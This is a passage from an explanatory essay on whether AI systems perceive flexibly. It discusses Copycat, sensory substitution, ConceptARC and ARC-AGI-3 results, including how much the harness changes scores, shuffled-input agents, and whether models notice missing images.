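Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter wrote the Copycat program to show how this could work. Copycat solves puzzles about strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should mrrjjj change to? The obvious answer is mrrkkk, which replaces the last group of letters with the next letter of the alphabet. But m, r and j don't form an alphabetical sequence as a, b and c do, while the lengths of their groups, 1, 2 and 3, do form a sequence. Someone who describes the string by these lengths will answer mrrjjjj, with lengths 1, 2 and 4. Copycat usually answers mrrkkk and occasionally mrrjjjj. It builds its descriptions with many small pieces of code, called codelets, which look for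 relations such as "same letter" or "next letter". The relations found so far affect which codelets run next.

Copycat can redescribe a string, but only with concepts its programmers supplied. In a review of Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, Burns (1995) mentions as a potential criticism that the designer codes the codelets in advance.

### Knowing how sensation changes with movement

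The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed in 2001 that seeing is a skill of exploring the world. On their account, a perceiver knows how its sensations will change when it moves. When someone walks towards a box, it takes up more of their field of view, and when they look to the left, it moves to the right. O'Regan and Noë hold that knowing such regularities makes the experience one of seeing a box.

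The standard example is sensory substitution, in which one sense substitutes for another. In the late 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a television camera to 400 small vibrating points that pressed against a blind person's back. With practice, users could recognise objects. By the usual account, they had to control the camera themselves, and they came to feel that the objects were in front of them rather than on their skin. A back is very unlike an eye, but the camera's signals change with movement much as visual signals do. Each picture had only 20 by 20 points, so moving the camera also gave users detail that a single picture lacked.

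Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray argued in 2012 that using such a device is more like reading than seeing. The dispute is mainly about what users experience. Either way, users have a perceptual capacity in the minimal sense, because what they say and do depends on the object in front of the camera.

The two theories suggest four tests:

- The system redescribes a scene when its task changes, as in the DNA example.
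- It chooses what to look at, as the users did when they moved the camera.
- It recovers when someone rearranges its inputs, as people can learn to use a picture that arrives through the skin.
- It notices when it cannot see. Someone who turns their head and finds that the picture stays the same can conclude that they are not looking at the room.

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. If it passes one because its makers trained it to, it is flexible in that respect, but the flexibility isn't emergent.

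### Does the description change with the task?

Veo 3 can turn the same photograph into an edge drawing or a map of separate objects, depending on the instruction. This is a kind of redescription, but the instruction specifies which description to produce. A harder version of the test requires the system to find the useful description itself.

ConceptARC is a set of puzzles of this harder kind. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced the puzzles, grouped by concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and reported that people did much better than machines. Later that year, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4 did substantially worse when given the puzzles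 as images than as text.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three newer models for the rule as well as the finished grid. Their study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, came from Mitchell's group and used 480 puzzles, presented both as images and as text in which a number from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. The researchers then judged whether each rule used the concept the puzzle's designers had intended. These are the results when the models could also run Python programs.

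| | Correct grid from text | Correct grid from image | Intended rule from image |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People, who worked from images, got 73.0% of the grids right. By this measure, o3 was as good as people when it worked from text. But for about 27% of its correct grids, o3 gave a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7% for people.

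In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The colour numbers were supposed to be arbitrary labels, so a rule that uses them depends on how the researchers wrote the puzzle down. The models' rules also mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often than people's did, and objects and shapes less often.

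The comparison with people has some weaknesses. People never had the numbers, so nobody knows whether they would have used them too. The researchers had no rules from people for incorrect grids and couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct ones. A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its answer, although the rule matched the grid in more than 90% of the cases examined. Across three runs, a model's rule stayed in the same category for only 54% to 56% of puzzles, so one answer is weak evidence of how a model usually solves that puzzle.

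With images, by contrast, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Such errors appeared in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overestimate a model's grasp of a concept when the model works from text and underestimate it when the model works from images. This seems right, so neither score alone can show whether a model found a suitable description.

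A better test of a rule is whether it keeps working across different inputs. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them as text to openly released models. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

If the model had an independent 63.5% chance of success on each grid, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 1% of the puzzles (0.635¹⁰). So it seems to have found a dependable rule for some puzzles and a partial rule, or none, for others. It did well on puzzles about position, such as which object is in the centre (83%), and badly on comparing objects (36% for "same and different") and counting (33%).

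Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity after it had received three examples of a puzzle. They compared it with the activity for two other puzzles, one requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and one requiring a different operation. The activity was closer to that for the same-operation puzzle 73.4% of the time, where chance is 50%, and still 71.6% of the time when the puzzles looked alike. The figure was lower, at 64.5%, when they grouped puzzles by concept instead of operation. The model therefore represents what the puzzle requires it to do, not only what the grids look like. This is roughly what one would expect if the task shapes the description, but the researchers point out that they haven't shown that the model uses this activity to solve the puzzles. They did not change the activity to see whether the answer changed.

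### Does the system choose what to look at?

Some of the systems discussed earlier can direct their own sensors. The simulated human figure turned its head to search a kitchen, although it was rewarded in part for looking at the target. Vision-language models with a cropping tool often chose the wrong part of an image to enlarge.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games that require exploration, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Without instructions, the player has to find out what the keys do and how to win by trying things, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random scores poorly.

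The player has to decide which action would be informative, but not where to point a camera, because it receives the whole frame at once. In one game, for instance, clicking a green support removes it, which the player can learn from one click but not from studying the first frame.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same model, depending on the *harness*, the software that passes frames to the model and its actions to the game. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features, which also preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The amount of reasoning before each action could also vary.

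| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. At the maximum level, the gap is 35.9 points.

Since the model and the games were the same, the gap shows how much the results depended on what the model could keep from one turn to the next. A person who forgot everything but their own notes after each move would probably do worse too. Memory apparently mattered more than thinking longer about each move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

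An earlier experiment supports this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves when the record got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead, the score rose to 38.3%.

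The gap doesn't show which of the two features helped Astra, because the adapter changes both at once. It also doesn't settle which score measures Astra's ability. If the system includes the software that manages its memory, 99.9% is the relevant figure. Harding and Sharadin draw a narrower boundary that makes this software only a background condition, and someone then has to specify which conditions count. ARC Prize will report both scores, and says that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

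The gap also reveals little about vision. In OpenAI's July tests, the models received each frame as text, so they didn't have to extract the colours or positions of cells from a picture. If the Astra runs used the same format, they tested what the model did with exact information about every cell. The designers intended the main difficulty to lie in reasoning rather than perception, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

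Even so, the adapter result is strong evidence that Astra chose informative actions. At maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A system that explored at random or repeated failed experiments couldn't have done this.

People and models explore somewhat differently. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public games and compared them with published records of language models playing the same games. Both groups often tested specific hypotheses, but people more often explored an unfamiliar situation without one. People also more often described a rule loosely, for example saying that an enemy "follows" the player without stating how far behind it stays. Half of the 144 human records contained such descriptions, compared with 14% of 119 successful records from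 models.

Models identified a rule before triggering it in 7% to 11% of cases, compared with 4% for people. This could mean that models use prior knowledge well, or that these public games were in their training data. The difference could also come from what each group reports, because people don't say everything they think.

People corrected 11 of their 15 mistaken beliefs about the rules, and the models corrected 451 of 593, about three-quarters in each case. A language model did much of the labelling, though the researchers checked samples and found few errors.

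### Can the system cope with rearranged inputs?

People can gradually adapt to rearranged vision. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down, and after about a week he could get around fairly well. Vision-language models did much worse on rotated and flipped pictures than on unaltered ones. CodeVision did better because it was trained to undo such changes.

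In 2021, Yujin Tang and David Ha built agents that tolerated a more drastic rearrangement (*The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*). In an ordinary network, each input has its own connections, so swapping two inputs is like swapping the wires from two instruments. Tang and Ha instead passed every input through an identical copy of one small network and combined the results by attention. In simplified form, the combined message is

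m = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where vᵢ is the message from input i and wᵢ is its weight. Both depend on what the input carries and not on its place in the list. A sum is the same in any order, so shuffling the inputs leaves m unchanged.

The agent must tell a position reading from a speed reading even though both go through the same network. In the control tasks, each copy of the network also received the agent's last action and kept a memory of its own signal. A push changes a cart's position reading differently from a pole's angle reading, so a copy can identify what its signal measures from how the signal changes after each action. This is close to what O'Regan and Noë think perceivers know, which is how their sensory input changes when they act.

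Tang and Ha's simulated four-legged walker kept going when they shuffled its 28 inputs every 200 time steps. Another agent could play the video game Pong using only 30% of the screen's patches, in shuffled order. Joachim Pedersen and Sebastian Risi showed in *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents* (2022) that simpler networks can also cope with rapid shuffling and with changes in the number of inputs.

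The agents tolerate shuffled inputs because of their design, so this tolerance isn't emergent. They did learn to identify their inputs, but only in narrow tasks, and nobody shuffled their actions. When the order of the inputs carries information, the agents can't use it unless they recover it from the signals.

Today's large language models are much more general but can be sensitive to arbitrary labels. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving an earlier kind of ARC puzzle, correctly referred to the numbers 3 and 6 as green and magenta, although the prompt never mentioned colours or named the test. The model had probably learned the colour code from training data. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues also suggest that models fit the standard numbering of these puzzles too closely. Replacing the numbers with other symbols leaves the puzzle unchanged, so if a model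 then does worse, its skill depends partly on a familiar format.

### Does the system notice when it cannot see?

Models mostly do badly on this test. Commercial models from 2025 often described images that nobody had sent. Qwen3-VL-32B never chose "unknown" when the image was missing, although it usually chose it when the image was random noise, which shows that a model can notice one kind of failure and miss another.

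A good test of whether a model notices missing images has to include present images too, because a model that always reported an image as missing would otherwise get a perfect score. The score can be the percentage of missing images that the model reports as missing, minus the percentage of present images that it wrongly reports as missing. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that reports 90% of missing images and 5% of present images as missing scores 85 percentage points.

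The walking robots do better in a narrow setting. The ANYmal controller that used both external and body sensing relied on body sensing when its view of the terrain was missing or misleading. Disagreement between the two is useful evidence of an error. If the camera shows solid ground but the foot sinks, either the image or the robot's interpretation of it is wrong.

A chat model usually has only one source of information about an image and can't move the camera. But ordinary software can check whether a file arrived, and a model that requests a crop of a missing file should get an error. Such checks would help the whole system notice a missing image. They wouldn't help when an image arrives but lacks the detail needed to answer, because the system would have to recognise that from the picture itself.

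### New categories and the actions that test them

Copycat had a fixed stock of concepts. A more flexible system would add its own, but it would need a way to judge whether a new concept was any good. In *On the Intrinsic Limits to Representationally-Adaptive Machine-Learning*, Windridge (2015) argues that judging new concepts requires action.

Suppose a robot has the concept of an object and assumes that two objects can't be in the same place. Then it drops a ball into a cup, and the ball ends up inside. The robot could now divide objects into containers and everything else. It can check whether an object is a container by trying to put something in it. It can check whether the category is useful by seeing if it shortens the description of what the robot can do in its world. If the world held only one cup, remembering that cup as an exception would be simpler.

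Windridge applies the same reasoning to objects. If each of n pixels can take P brightness values, there are Pⁿ possible pictures, so a grid of 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the scene always consists of three known objects, each at one of 100 positions, there are only 100³, or a million, states to distinguish. Describing the scene by the objects' positions works only if the objects keep their shape when they move, which a robot can test by pushing them.

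Something has to stay fixed while the categories change, or the system couldn't compare its old and new descriptions. According to Windridge, the fixed parts are the system's basic actions and a lowest level of description. A robot can treat its map or position as uncertain, but it has to take as given that it issued the command "turn left". If someone secretly swapped the left and right commands, the robot couldn't distinguish this from the world becoming its mirror image. This may not matter in practice, since the robot can learn to get around in either case.

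Windridge goes further and claims that a brain that only ever watched a film of the world would not divide it into objects. DINO is some evidence against this, since it took no actions and still learned to outline objects in photographs. The photographers' choices and the engineers' crops may have partly replaced movement, but if so, the system itself doesn't have to act, as long as its training data contains the results of suitable actions by others.

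The weaker claim is more convincing. Watching can suggest a category, but when two categories fit everything observed so far, the quickest way to choose between them is often to take an action whose result depends on which one is right. The action needn't be physical. Windridge counts a program that moves between web pages as acting, and a player in ARC-AGI-3 does the same kind of thing by clicking a coloured block to find out whether it can be removed.

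### Are present systems flexible?

ARC Prize makes the best case that some of these capacities amount to flexible perception. It set up ARC-AGI-3 to test whether AI could efficiently work out the rules of unfamiliar games and reach goals nobody had stated, and it says Astra could. In robotics, π0.7 could reverse familiar tasks on instruction, such as taking out dishes it had learned to put in, so it could act on the same objects in different ways.

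One of the main objections comes from the foundation's earlier paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, which argues that reasoning models, unlike humans, succeed only where they have enough knowledge of a subject and have been trained with exact feedback. The best score at the time was below 1%, and Astra's results weaken the objection for games of this kind. But Astra might have practised on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could generate millions of puzzles and train on the solutions, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did something like this.

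Drawing on practice with other games wouldn't make Astra's exploration inflexible. People draw on other games too. Liu and colleagues found comparisons to outside knowledge in 26% of the human records and 22% of the successful model records. One human player took an object for a teleport pipe from Mario, then dropped the idea when the game didn't respond as expected. Flexibility depends on being able to give up a familiar description when it fails, and the models' rate of correction suggests that they often can, at least in the records of successful play.

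ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the test. That is fair for the adapter score, but the score doesn't show how the model performs when the rules change or when nobody can say exactly what counts as winning.

Beger and colleagues object that models often succeed with less abstract descriptions than people use. They accept that unfamiliar descriptions can be valuable in science, for example in finding patterns in proteins. A rule based on colour numbers may show some flexibility, since the model found a regularity that the designers had overlooked. But such a rule becomes a weakness when it fails on the next grid, as Gemini's did. The results from ConceptARC at Scale are therefore more troubling than any difference between the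 models' concepts and people's, because a rule that fails on some grids is less useful whichever concepts it involves. Those results come from openly released models, and Astra might do much better.

The original argument by Chalmers and colleagues also applies to many current vision-language models. In the usual design, a visual encoder processes the picture without receiving the question, so it produces the same numbers whether the user asks what a sign says or how far away it is. This looks a lot like the separate module that they rejected. The language part can use different numbers for different questions, so the system as a whole can still vary its description, but it can't recover a detail that the encoder left out. A model that crops the picture and runs the encoder again partly avoids this problem, because the question now affects what the encoder receives, but it still has to select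 the right part of the picture to enlarge.
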